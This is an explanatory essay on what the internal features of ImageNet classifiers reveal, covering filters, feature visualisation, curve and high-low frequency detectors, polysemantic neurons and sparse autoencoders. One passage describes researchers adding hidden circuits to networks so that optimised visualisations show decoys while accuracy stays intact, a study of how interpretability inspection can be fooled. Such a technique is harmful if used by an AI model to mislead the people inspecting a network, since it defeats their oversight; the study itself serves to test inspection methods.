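# What the internal features of image classifiers reveal: early-layer features and similar activations in ImageNet networks

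## How an image classifier works and the two observations at issue

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "leopard" or "cherry". Since 2012, nearly all the good ones have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled examples sets the constants in this arithmetic, called weights. Researchers then have to work out what these millions of weights detect, because nobody specified what a leopard looks like.

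Studies of image classifiers repeatedly find that the layers nearest the pixels contain simple detectors for things like edges and patches of colour, and that the layers nearest the label produce similar numbers for images that look alike. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which introduced the network now called AlexNet, reported both observations. Many readers have since taken them as evidence that such networks represent categories much as people do. Whether that inference is justified depends a good deal on how the networks work.

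### The photographs and their labels

The training images come from ImageNet, which began in 2009 with over 3 million labelled images in more than 5,000 categories. The datasets then in common use held tens of thousands of images, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). Most research uses a smaller set that the organisers of an annual competition settled on in 2012. It contains 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Its 1,000 classes are mostly animals, plants, foods and tools, with some places such as lakesides.

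The classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and the organisers chose them so that no class contains another. They found candidate pictures by entering the class names into image search engines in several languages, then paid online workers to vote on whether each picture showed the named object. When they checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found five wrong labels. If a trained network sorts photographs into human categories, part of that agreement comes from the labels, because people chose the classes and approved the pictures.

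The choice of classes also affects what a network has to learn. In 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difficulty with a Siberian husky and an Eskimo dog, which are separate classes. More than a tenth of the test involves telling dogs apart, and a network would do this badly if it ignored the fine detail of coats and faces.

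### From pixels to activations

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Leave colour aside for a moment. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small grids of weights, and slides each one across the image. At every position it multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath and adds up the products. Here is a filter with nine weights:

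```
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
-1  0  1
```

A 3×3 filter with the weights (−1, 0, 1) in every row is a "vertical-edge detector", meaning that its weighted sum is large on vertical edges and small on most other things. On a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right, with pixel values (0, 0, 1) in every row, each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 1) = 1, so the three rows together give 3. On a uniform patch, however bright, the left column cancels the right one and the total is 0. A horizontal edge, with two rows of zeros above a row of ones, also gives 0.

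Even when we can read all nine weights, the output alone doesn't identify what was in the patch. A smooth ramp from dark to bright, with rows (0, 0.5, 1), also gives 3 because the middle weight is zero. A sharp edge at half the contrast gives only 1.5.

Training can produce such a filter without anyone designing it. In *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, a filter with two weights starts from random values, and training adjusts it until its output matches an edge map produced by the hand-made filter (1, −1). After ten steps the weights are about 1.04 and −0.93. The target output in that exercise almost guarantees an edge detector. ImageNet training provides only a label for the network's final output and no such target for the early layers, so it is a finding that edge detectors appear there.

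After the weighted sum, the layer adds a constant (the bias) and replaces any negative result with zero. This last step is rectification, and the number that comes out is the activation:

activation = max(0, Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

With a bias of zero, the mirror-image edge, with rows (1, 0, 0), gives −3, so the activation is 0. Detecting both kinds of edge takes a second filter with the signs reversed. Rectification also makes depth useful. A weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum, so without a nonlinear function between layers, a stack of them could do no more than one layer. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that rectification also speeds up training, with a small rectified network reaching a 25% training error six times faster than one with an older, S-shaped function.

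A neuron, or channel, is one learned detector that applies the same weights at every position in the image. By this definition, AlexNet's first layer has 96 neurons. Each covers 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. The AlexNet paper counts each position as a separate neuron, which gives 650,000 for the whole network. A feature is the property of the image that a neuron, or a combination of neurons in a layer, responds to.

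Some layers perform pooling, which divides a neuron's grid of activations into small blocks and replaces each block with its largest or average value. This makes the output insensitive to some small shifts in the activations, but not all. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* illustrates this with a single response of 1 in a 4 × 4 grid, pooled in blocks of 2 × 2. Moving the response from the first column to the second doesn't change the output, but moving it to the third column shifts the pooled response to the next cell.

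The next convolutional layer runs its own filters over these grids of activations, usually across many neurons at once, so it can respond to a vertical edge in one place together with a horizontal edge in another. The area of the image that a neuron depends on, called its receptive field, grows with each layer. With 3 × 3 filters, it is 5 × 5 pixels in the second layer and 7 × 7 in the third, and pooling makes it grow faster. Small receptive fields limit what early layers can detect. A first-layer neuron in AlexNet depends on only 11 × 11 pixels of a 224 × 224 image, so it can't detect a whole leopard that fills the frame.

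### From activations to a label

At the top sits the last hidden layer, which in AlexNet has 4,096 neurons. Their activations for one image form a vector, *h*. Each class *j* has its own list of weights *wⱼ*, one per neuron, and its own bias, and the class score is

sⱼ = wⱼ · h + bⱼ

The network labels an image with the class that scores highest. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, an operation called softmax. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* uses the classes cat, chicken and dog as an example. Scores of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 become probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

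Training usually measures the network's error with cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct class. If the picture shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is 2.30. For the chicken picture, a training step raises the chicken score in proportion to 0.31 (the gap between 0.69 and 1) and lowers the cat and dog scores in proportion to 0.21 and 0.10. The backpropagation algorithm calculates how much every weight in every layer contributed to the loss, and training adjusts each weight accordingly. AlexNet went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times, which took five to six days on two graphics cards.

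This objective contains no term for edges, object parts, or resemblance between classes. The target for each image is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the correct class, so the targets for any two classes are equally far apart. If the network assigns probability 0.1 to "husky" for a husky photograph, the loss is the same whether the other 0.9 goes to "Eskimo dog" or to "teapot". So if a trained network produces similar activations for huskies and Eskimo dogs, the labels didn't directly specify that similarity.

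Within a class, however, the task itself makes the vectors somewhat similar. Any network that learns to recognise whippets has to give every whippet photograph a high whippet score using the same list of weights, which pulls the photographs' vectors towards a common direction.

### The networks that recur

AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes input from the entire previous layer. It has 60 million weights and biases. Averaging the predictions of seven networks of this type won the 2012 competition with a top-5 error (the share of images whose correct label was not among the five most probable) of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. On the 2010 version of the data, AlexNet's top-1 error (the share of images whose most probable label was wrong) was 37.5%.

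Szegedy and colleagues entered InceptionV1 in the 2014 ImageNet competition under the name GoogLeNet. It has 22 layers and a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet. Its modules run filters of several sizes in parallel, and researchers still use the modules' names, such as 3b and 4e, to identify a neuron's location.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced ResNet-50 in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They had noticed that plain networks got worse with more layers. A 34-layer network made more errors than an 18-layer one, even on the training images. To address this, they used a shortcut that adds a block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn a correction. With 50 layers, the top-1 error fell to 22.85%.

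InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 both finish by averaging each neuron's activations over all positions, which leaves 1,024 values in InceptionV1 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. Each value measures how strongly a detector responded overall, but not where in the image.

Vision transformers use self-attention instead of a stack of convolutions. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into square patches and turned each patch into a vector. Self-attention lets every patch's vector use information from all the others. The network also processes an extra vector, the classification token, and computes the class scores from its final representation. Their best model reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet after training on an additional 303 million images. Because attention spans the whole image from the first layer, early-layer features in these networks are not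 necessarily limited to a small area.

### Two observations, three claims

Both of the 2012 observations appear in a short section of the AlexNet paper headed "Qualitative evaluations". The first is that the first-layer filters had come to detect particular orientations and spatial frequencies, along with some coloured blobs. The second is that images with nearby vectors in the last hidden layer tended to show the same kind of thing, such as dogs or elephants, in a variety of poses and with quite different pixels. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that when two images have close vectors, we can say that the network's higher levels "consider them to be similar". This convenient phrase describes a small distance between two lists of numbers as something like a judgement.

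People draw claims of very different strength from these findings. The weakest is that the network's activations track visual properties, meaning that some activation changes in a regular way as more of a property appears in the picture. A stronger claim is that the network uses those properties to choose the label, and the strongest is that it represents the category as people do. Evidence against tracking would refute both stronger claims, because a network can't use a property that none of its activations carry, but evidence for tracking does much less to support them.

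Even identifying what a neuron tracks is difficult, because photographs of dogs also show fur. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes researchers as divided over whether meaningful features exist at all, and as lacking clear language to distinguish "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from an object detector. A neuron that activates strongly on every dog in ImageNet could be either. Telling them apart requires pictures in which fur and dogs appear separately, such as one of a furry cushion.

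Even if we know which property a neuron responds to, the class-score formula shows that the label may not depend on that response. A neuron in the last hidden layer could respond perfectly to whiskers but have a weight of zero for every class. It could also have large weights and make no difference if they were the same for every class, because it would add the same amount to every score and softmax depends only on the differences between scores. For example, adding 5 to each of the scores 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 leaves the probabilities at 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. An early neuron can fail to affect the label in more ways, since any later layer might cancel its contribution.

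Causal evidence can also mislead if it concerns the wrong step between image and label. To argue that certain InceptionV1 neurons detect curves, Olah and colleagues adjusted an image to maximize such a neuron's activation, and curves reliably appeared. This establishes that curves cause the neuron to respond, but it doesn't show what that response affects later in the network. They separately traced the neuron's connections to later neurons that detect circles and spirals, but those are still some layers before the label. The direct test of whether the network uses the activation to choose a label is to change the activation and see whether the label changes.

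Concluding that a network recognises objects as people do requires an even larger inference. A network that recognised dogs by their fur would be using a real property of dogs and would get most photographs right. A person would still recognise a dog in a line drawing with no fur. The network and the person could agree on almost every ordinary photograph, because a dog's shape and fur nearly always appear together, so a high score on ImageNet would not reveal the difference.

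Early-layer detectors reveal very little about how a network represents leopards or teapots, because it uses the same edge detectors for both. This is easy to overlook because the detectors do resemble something biological. Starting in 1959, the neurophysiologists Hubel and Wiesel found that the early stages of animals' visual cortex respond to edges and related shapes. The Dive into Deep Learning chapter on convolutions concludes that learned filters "correspond to receptive fields and feature maps in the brain", and takes this as a sign of being on the right track. That may well be right for a first stage of vision.

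The similar activations in the last hidden layer are at least about categories, but the 2012 evaluation included no measurements of people. The only human judgment was that of a reader who looked at a figure and found the retrieved dogs and elephants sensible. A real comparison needs data on which images people find similar and which ones they misclassify, collected with the same images used for the network.

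## Finding out what early-layer features detect

Researchers can test the weakest of the three claims, that activations track visual properties, one neuron at a time. In the first layer, they can infer much of what a neuron detects directly from its weights. In deeper layers, they have to work from images: those that activate the neuron most, an image produced by tracing a single activation back to the input, or one generated to activate the neuron strongly. They can use these images to form a hypothesis about what the neuron detects, then test it with drawings made for that purpose.

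### Reading the first layer's weights

The weights in a first-layer filter multiply pixel values, so they have the same layout as a small colour picture. We can view each of AlexNet's 96 filters as a thumbnail by treating each group of three weights as the red, green and blue of one pixel. Some thumbnails show parallel light and dark stripes at one angle. These resemble Gabor filters, a standard mathematical model of an edge detector in which the stripes fade out towards the sides. Others show soft blobs of colour.

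AlexNet was too big for one graphics card, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split its filters evenly between two cards that exchanged activations only at certain layers. After training, the 48 first-layer filters on one card were largely insensitive to colour, while the 48 on the other mostly responded to particular colours. This happened in every run, whatever the random starting weights, although which card had the colour-specific filters could vary.

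The training objective doesn't specify this division. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found it again when they retrained AlexNet, split the first layers of other architectures in two, and trained on Places, a dataset of scenes, instead of ImageNet. They also studied versions of InceptionV1 whose first two layers have no split. They applied singular value decomposition to the absolute values of the weights between those layers to find the main patterns of connection between neurons. The largest pattern separated colour filters from black-and-white ones. So the two kinds of filter feed largely different neurons even without a split, and dividing the network seems to put each kind on its own card.

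The thumbnails can also reveal a badly designed layer. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) noticed that AlexNet's filters had very fine stripes and very coarse patterns but little in between. They shrank the filters to 7 × 7 pixels and moved them two pixels at a time instead of four. The new first layers retained more information, and the network classified images better. Both versions have edge detectors, but the particular set depends on the chosen filter size.

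Displaying a filter's weights as a colour image works only for the first layer. A second-layer filter in AlexNet has 5 × 5 × 48 weights, where the 48 channels are outputs of first-layer neurons, and there is no natural way to show them as colours.

### Collecting the images that activate a neuron most

One way to find out what a neuron detects is to run the network on a large set of photographs and look at the ones that activate the neuron most. For a convolutional neuron, researchers usually find the position where it responded most strongly and crop the photograph to the receptive field at that position. Zeiler and Fergus displayed the top nine patches for each neuron, because you can't tell from a single patch which of its properties could change without affecting the response.

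Even nine patches can be misleading. For one neuron in their fifth layer, the patches seemed to have little in common. The neuron was responding to the grass in the background, but a viewer would naturally look at the objects in the foreground. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) describes the opposite problem, where the patches have too much in common. Many of the top images for neuron 379 in InceptionV1's layer 3b show clocks, but the neuron seems to respond to part of the clock's round rim.

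Early-layer features in vision transformers often respond in just a few of the patches that make up an image, sometimes in only one, so viewers can learn almost nothing about them from a gallery of whole photographs. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) therefore shows the most activating patches instead. Its features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of learned features.

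### Projecting an activation back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus found the grass with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the trained network's operations in reverse. They chose one activation, set all the others in its layer to zero, and repeated three steps until they reached the pixels.

1. Unpool. Suppose a pooling block held the activations 0, 3, 1 and 2, so that only the 3 went on to the next layer. During the forward pass the method records which position held the maximum. On the way back it puts the value there and fills the other three places with zeros.
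2. Rectify. Activations in the original network are never negative, so the method replaces any negative value in the reconstruction with zero.
3. Filter. Each remaining value stamps a copy of its filter, multiplied by that value, onto the layer below. In practice this means running the same filters flipped vertically and horizontally.

For a 3 × 3 vertical-edge filter with rows (−1, 0, 1), the deconvnet turns an activation of 3 into three rows of (−3, 0, 3), which is a picture of a sharp edge. A smooth ramp can also give this filter an activation of 3, and the deconvnet then produces the same picture. The picture shows the pattern in the filter's weights, which can differ from what was in the photograph. In deeper layers, the reconstructions look like fragments of the particular photograph because the recorded positions of the maxima bring in its details.

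Using this method, Zeiler and Fergus reported that second-layer neurons responded to corners and combinations of edges with colours, and third-layer neurons to textures such as mesh. Fourth-layer neurons responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer neurons to whole objects, such as keyboards, in varied poses. To check that the reconstructions showed the right part of the image, they slid a grey square across a photograph. The activation fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the reconstruction. This is good evidence about the region's location, but it doesn't show which property of the region matters, because a grey square removes the colour, texture and shape all at once.

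### Building an image that excites the neuron

Both of these methods start from photographs, in which fur comes with dogs and rims come with clocks. Optimisation drops the photographs. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic recipe, in which *a*(*x*) is the neuron's activation for image *x*:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

The derivative gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the activation, and η sets the step size. The program starts from random noise and repeats the step until it reaches a limit or the activation stops growing. It may find only a local peak rather than the highest possible activation.

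For the vertical-edge filter, the derivative equals the filter whenever the neuron is active. Every step darkens the left column, brightens the right one and leaves the middle one unchanged. If pixel values have to stay between 0 and 1, the process ends with an activation of 3, and the middle column keeps its initial random greys. A viewer couldn't tell from this image alone that the middle column is irrelevant, but starting again from different noise would reveal it.

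With a real network, the plain recipe produces images full of fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization*. They don't fully understand why, though layers that skip or pool positions seem to contribute. Researchers add constraints to get recognisable pictures. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which suppresses noise but also weakens genuine edges. They can shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns robust to these changes remain. They can also restrict the search to images that are realistic according to a second model. This gives the most photographic results, but it may be unclear whether a detail came from the network under study or from the second model.

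Another addition, the diversity term, rewards a batch of images for differing from one another. For one neuron in layer 4a, the ordinary optimised image had eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes, one curved upwards, and most of what remained was fur texture. The photographs also suggested that the neuron responds to fur texture, since they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, the term produces images of things with no apparent connection, such as cats, foxes and cars.

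*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed constraints can introduce biases from outside the network, and proposes a method based on a model of natural images. The 2017 concern about separating that model's contribution from the classifier's seems to apply here too.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) found a different problem when it applied optimisation to TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain region known to respond to faces, the image with the highest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends choosing representative images by eye from several runs. This may be sensible for illustration, but it is risky as evidence because someone who expects a face will choose the most face-like image.

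### When optimised images have little to do with photographs

An optimised image shows something that activates the neuron, but it may not explain the neuron's response to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tried to create cases in which the image activates the neuron without explaining that response.

Researchers added a small circuit to InceptionV1 with a classifier that distinguished photographs from images under optimisation with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passes on the original neuron's activation for a photograph and a decoy's activation for an image under optimisation. The optimised images could then show anything the researchers wanted, including the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they used no classifier. Because optimised images usually push activations far beyond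 anything photographs produce, they added filters that stay at zero until the activation is abnormally high. All 512 neurons in one layer then had nearly identical optimised images, and accuracy didn't change.

These results require someone to sabotage the network, so they matter mainly to people inspecting a network that someone else trained. Geirhos and colleagues tested an ordinary network, an unmodified InceptionV1, by comparing the activations caused in every layer by the optimised image for each class score with those caused by photographs of that class. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The optimised images scored about 0 through the first two thirds of the layers. In many of these layers, the activations from an optimised crocodile image were no more similar to those from a crocodile photograph than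 the activations from a pizza photograph were.

This is a serious problem for pictures of late neurons, but it bears less directly on pictures of early ones. An image optimised for a class score can excite the early layers in any way that eventually raises the score. An image optimised for a neuron in the third or fourth layer passes through far fewer layers before reaching its target, which leaves less room for unusual activations along the way. The comparison didn't include images optimised for early neurons.

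Another of their findings applies to layers at any depth. In ResNet-50, 156 neurons, or 0.69% of the total, output zero for every image in the ImageNet training set. The optimised images for these neurons look as ordinary as those for other neurons. But a neuron that never activates on a photograph can't be helping to classify photographs, even if its optimised image looks convincing. InceptionV1, the network used to make most of the well-known optimised images, has no such neurons.

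Geirhos and colleagues also proved that the problem can't go away entirely. Even if we know which images give a neuron its lowest and highest activations, and what those activations are, we can't guarantee a better prediction for a new image than their midpoint without strong assumptions about the neuron. For example, suppose two neurons respond only to brightness *x*, between 0 and 1. One outputs *x* and the other outputs *x*²⁰. Both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so they have the same optimised images. But at a brightness of 0.9, the first outputs 0.9 and the second about 0.12.

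The theorem concerns what someone could conclude from the extreme images alone. Geirhos and colleagues say they don't consider the method a dead end, and a researcher can also measure the response at 0.9.

### Whether people can predict a neuron's response

If a set of pictures explains a neuron, people who have studied the pictures should be able to say which of two new photographs will activate the neuron more. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports a test of this with more than 1,900 online workers. Each trial showed reference images, either photographs or optimised images, that produced very high and very low activations in a neuron. The worker then chose between two new photographs, so guessing would be right half the time.

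The study covered 767 neurons in nine networks, which had from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and were trained on anywhere from about a million to 400 million images. Bigger networks did not have clearer neurons, despite having more of them. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks beat InceptionV1. Photographs also helped more than optimised images did. A neuron's depth in the network mostly made no difference, although the study left out the very first convolutional layers.

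The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs had the most extreme activations in ImageNet. For two of the networks, the researchers also used photographs with less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. Performance dropped sharply even at that level, where a photograph activates the neuron more strongly than 99% of photographs do. For the ResNet-50, they also tried optimised references, and people given those did little better than chance.

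Moderate activations may come from a separate group of images with a different cause. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, which they took as evidence against this. The evidence is fairly weak, since activations from two causes can easily overlap in one peak. Either way, a gallery of top images gives people a poor idea of how the neuron responds to other images.

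### Measuring the whole range, then drawing test images

Cammarata and colleagues examined the full range of activations for neuron 379 in layer 3b, which they believed detects curves at one orientation. It activates in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and patches with no curve. The strongest activations came reliably from curves. But strong activations are so rare that the neuron responds weakly or not at all to most of the patches he would call curves.

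Whether that is bad for the hypothesis depends on whether we count all responses equally or weight them by strength. If a neuron outputs 1 on ninety patches and 20 on ten, the strong responses are a tenth of the cases but supply 200 of the total activation of 290. By the weighted measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of neuron 379's output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling mistakes and noise. They used optimised images to trace many of these responses to faint curves that the labelling had missed, so their explanation relies partly on the method that Geirhos and colleagues later questioned.

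Drawings provide stronger evidence than photographs because a photograph of a curve also has a colour, a texture and a subject, whereas a drawing has only what the experimenter puts in. The experimenters rendered curves at many orientations and degrees of bend and recorded the activation for each one. A plot of activation against a single property is called a tuning curve, a tool borrowed from neuroscience. The tuning curve for neuron 379 peaks around one orientation, and those for the other curve detectors in the layer peak around other orientations. Simple drawings, with no objects such as clocks in them, produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the ImageNet average. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

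They also tested angles, in case the neuron responded to any shape that pointed the right way. Angles did activate it, though less than curves, and the activation rose as they made the corner rounder. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely perceptible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations. Drawings also test only the properties that someone thought to vary.

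The tuning curves had gaps at some orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) filled some of them with features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from combinations of neurons. Tests with the same kind of drawn curves confirmed what these features detect. A survey that checks neurons one by one can therefore miss some of the features in a family.

### A catalogue of InceptionV1's first five layers

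Olah's group at OpenAI used these methods to sort the 1,056 neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into families. According to *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, Dynamically Typed's blog post about the catalogue, line detectors and colour-contrast detectors make up 85% of the first layer. The line detectors are Gabor filters, and they almost always come in pairs with opposite signs.

The second layer combines these pairs. The vertical-edge filter and its opposite each respond to only one of the two mirror-image edges. Their activations add up to 3 for either edge, so a neuron that sums them responds whichever side is darker. Some cells in the visual cortex behave the same way.

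In the third layer, about a quarter of the neurons respond best to a single longer line, and the first tiny curves and corners appear. The fourth layer, 3a, has fuller curves, small circles, triangles, and neurons that respond to an absence of colour. The fifth, 3b, has detectors for boundaries between objects, for small heads, and for fur that parts in a particular direction. The fur detectors probably developed partly because ImageNet includes 120 dog breeds.

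The researchers chose the catalogue's families themselves, and they say some are just convenient groupings. They studied a few neurons in detail but spent only a few minutes on many others. A good number of neurons in layer 3b fit no simple description, such as those that respond to some animal body parts and much else. Automatic labelling wouldn't necessarily do better. One method, which compares each neuron's activations with a list of labelled concepts, matched a 3b neuron to "cat", although the neuron appears to detect whiskers pointing left.

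### High-low frequency detectors

Fifteen neurons in layer 3a respond when one side of their receptive field has high-frequency detail (brightness that varies quickly across the image) and the other side is smooth. Nobody expected this feature, which makes it the most useful entry in the catalogue for answering a sceptic, who could say that people find edges and curves in these pictures because they expect to.

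*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) applied the full sequence of tests to these neurons. The optimised images all had a fine pattern on one side and a smooth one on the other, even with a diversity term. The photographs that activated the neurons most often showed a sharp object in front of a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone or the feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others showed brushed metal next to a shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. Some had a change in detail but no boundary between objects, which rules out the simpler explanation that the neurons detect object boundaries. The researchers then drew patterns that varied in orientation and in the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen neurons covered all 360 degrees.

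The weights provided a check that doesn't depend on interpreting a picture of the neuron itself. All fifteen neurons get their strongest inputs from the same two groups in the previous layer. Drawn textures showed that one group responds to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones. On one side of each detector, the weights are positive for the fine-pattern group and negative for the coarse-pattern group, and on the other side the signs are reversed. Detectors with different orientations have rotated versions of this arrangement.

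Similar neurons appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. An AlexNet trained on Places also has likely candidates. The detectors are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But all of these networks learned from photographs, and cameras blur whatever is out of focus, so the detectors may result as much from the effects of lenses as from the objects photographed.

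## Interpreting a neuron that responds to unrelated images

Many neurons deeper in InceptionV1 are harder to describe than high-low frequency detectors. The best known of them is neuron 55 in layer 4e (4e:55), which activates strongly on both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Layer 4e is the seventh of the network's nine modules and has 832 neurons.

Olah and colleagues made this neuron their main example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to seemingly unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* quotes their full list as "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". They considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle property, but rejected the idea because some of the optimised images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, others furry legs, and others the shiny front of a car. In October 2026, co-author Nick Cammarata changed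 his mind and argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the supposed mixture was a misreading. He now thinks the pictures share a V shape.

You can't tell from a high activation in 4e:55 alone whether a photograph shows a cat or a car. If most neurons are like that, the network's activations may still track visual properties, but only in combination. Studying neurons one at a time, as the catalogue of early layers did, would then be a poor way to identify those properties.

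### How a network could store more features than it has neurons

The leading explanation for neurons like 4e:55 was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A direction is a fixed pattern of activation across the layer, such as "neuron 1 high, neuron 2 slightly negative". Telling 1,000 classes apart probably takes more features than the layer has neurons (832), so sharing neurons would help if later layers could still distinguish the features.

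Astral Codex Ten gives a small example with two neurons and five features. The arithmetic is easiest if activations can be negative and the directions for cat, boat, car, cup and tree are spaced evenly in that order, 72° apart. A later neuron reads one feature by taking a weighted sum of the two activations, with the feature's own direction as the weights. When only a cat is present, at strength 1, the reading for cat is 1. The readings for its neighbours, boat and tree, are cos 72°, or 0.31, and those for car and cup are cos 144°, or −0.81. If each later neuron has a bias of −0.35, then after rectification cat reads 0.65 and everything else reads 0, so the two neurons can represent five features without confusing them.

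This fails when a cat and a car appear together. Cat and car then each have a value of 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while boat, which lies between them on the pentagon, has a value of 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. After the bias and rectification, cat and car are both zero and only boat remains active, even though there is no boat in the picture.

So superposition works well only for features that seldom occur together, but they don't have to resemble each other. Many pairings would also work almost equally well, so another training run might pair cats with teapots instead of cars. A fairly direct test would be to retrain InceptionV1 from several random starts and check whether cats are paired with cars each time.

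There was little evidence that InceptionV1 does anything like this. Olah and colleagues had found a car detector whose output seemed to spread, in the next layer, across several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They took this to mean that the network stored its car feature in the dog neurons, from which a later layer could recover it, because cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place.

### Pulling overlapping features apart

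If features overlap, a researcher has to separate them before describing them, usually with a sparse autoencoder. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a small language model. The model's own neurons were much harder to interpret. For the median neuron, the person rating them couldn't form any hypothesis about what it represented.

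A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activation vector *h*, computes a much longer vector *f*, and then tries to rebuild *h* from it:

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Each entry of *f* is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is that feature's direction. Training adjusts all these constants to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises the use of features, so most entries of *f* end up at zero for any given image. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Designers usually fix the length of every direction at 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

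In the pentagon, a boat at strength 1 produces exactly the same two activations as a cat and a car at strength 1.62 each. Both descriptions rebuild the vector perfectly, but the boat has a lower penalty because its total strength is 1, compared with 3.24 for the pair. If a photograph really does contain a cat and a car, each at strength 1, a boat at 0.62 also fits perfectly. It has a lower penalty than the true description, whose total strength is 2, and the mistake can't be detected from the two activations. A sparse autoencoder gets the right answer only when few features are present at once, which is an assumption made before examining the network.

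In 2024, Liv Gorton used a sparse autoencoder to find some of InceptionV1's missing curve detectors. It also split some apparently polysemantic neurons into features that were easier to describe. The curve detectors are good evidence for the method because she knew what to look for. A network that detects curves at most angles would be expected to detect them at the others too. Most work with sparse autoencoders has no such target, and people look at whatever features come out. That is risky because sparse autoencoders also find describable features in language models with random weights, which have learned nothing.

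Gorton's result doesn't settle whether superposition explains 4e:55, though. A curve halfway between the preferred angles of two detectors could activate both moderately, so moderate activity in both would indicate a curve at that angle. An autoencoder could assign this combination its own feature. It is much less surprising for two neighbouring curve detectors to represent an intermediate angle together than for one neuron to respond to both cats and cars.

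### The V shape

Cammarata published his essay on 15 October 2026 on the website of his employer, Goodfire, which studies the insides of neural networks. He labelled it a working hypothesis. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes the essay's passage about neuron 4e:55. Cammarata had seen the grid of cat and car pictures hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what one thing they might all show. He then decided almost at once that this was "not a cat and car neuron" but a V-shape neuron.

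A cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen from an angle both contain a V shape. This alone is weak evidence that the neuron responds to Vs, since two kinds of picture can always share some shape. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also activates for the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes. These examples are stronger evidence because the description "cats and cars" would not predict a pool table.

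Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to HeadTopics, the revised position is that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature underlying both. This claim is weaker than the original. In the first version, a cat's face matters only because it contains a V, so any equally clear V should activate the neuron as strongly. In the revised version, the V might explain why cats and cars came to share a neuron, while whiskers or headlights still add to the activation.

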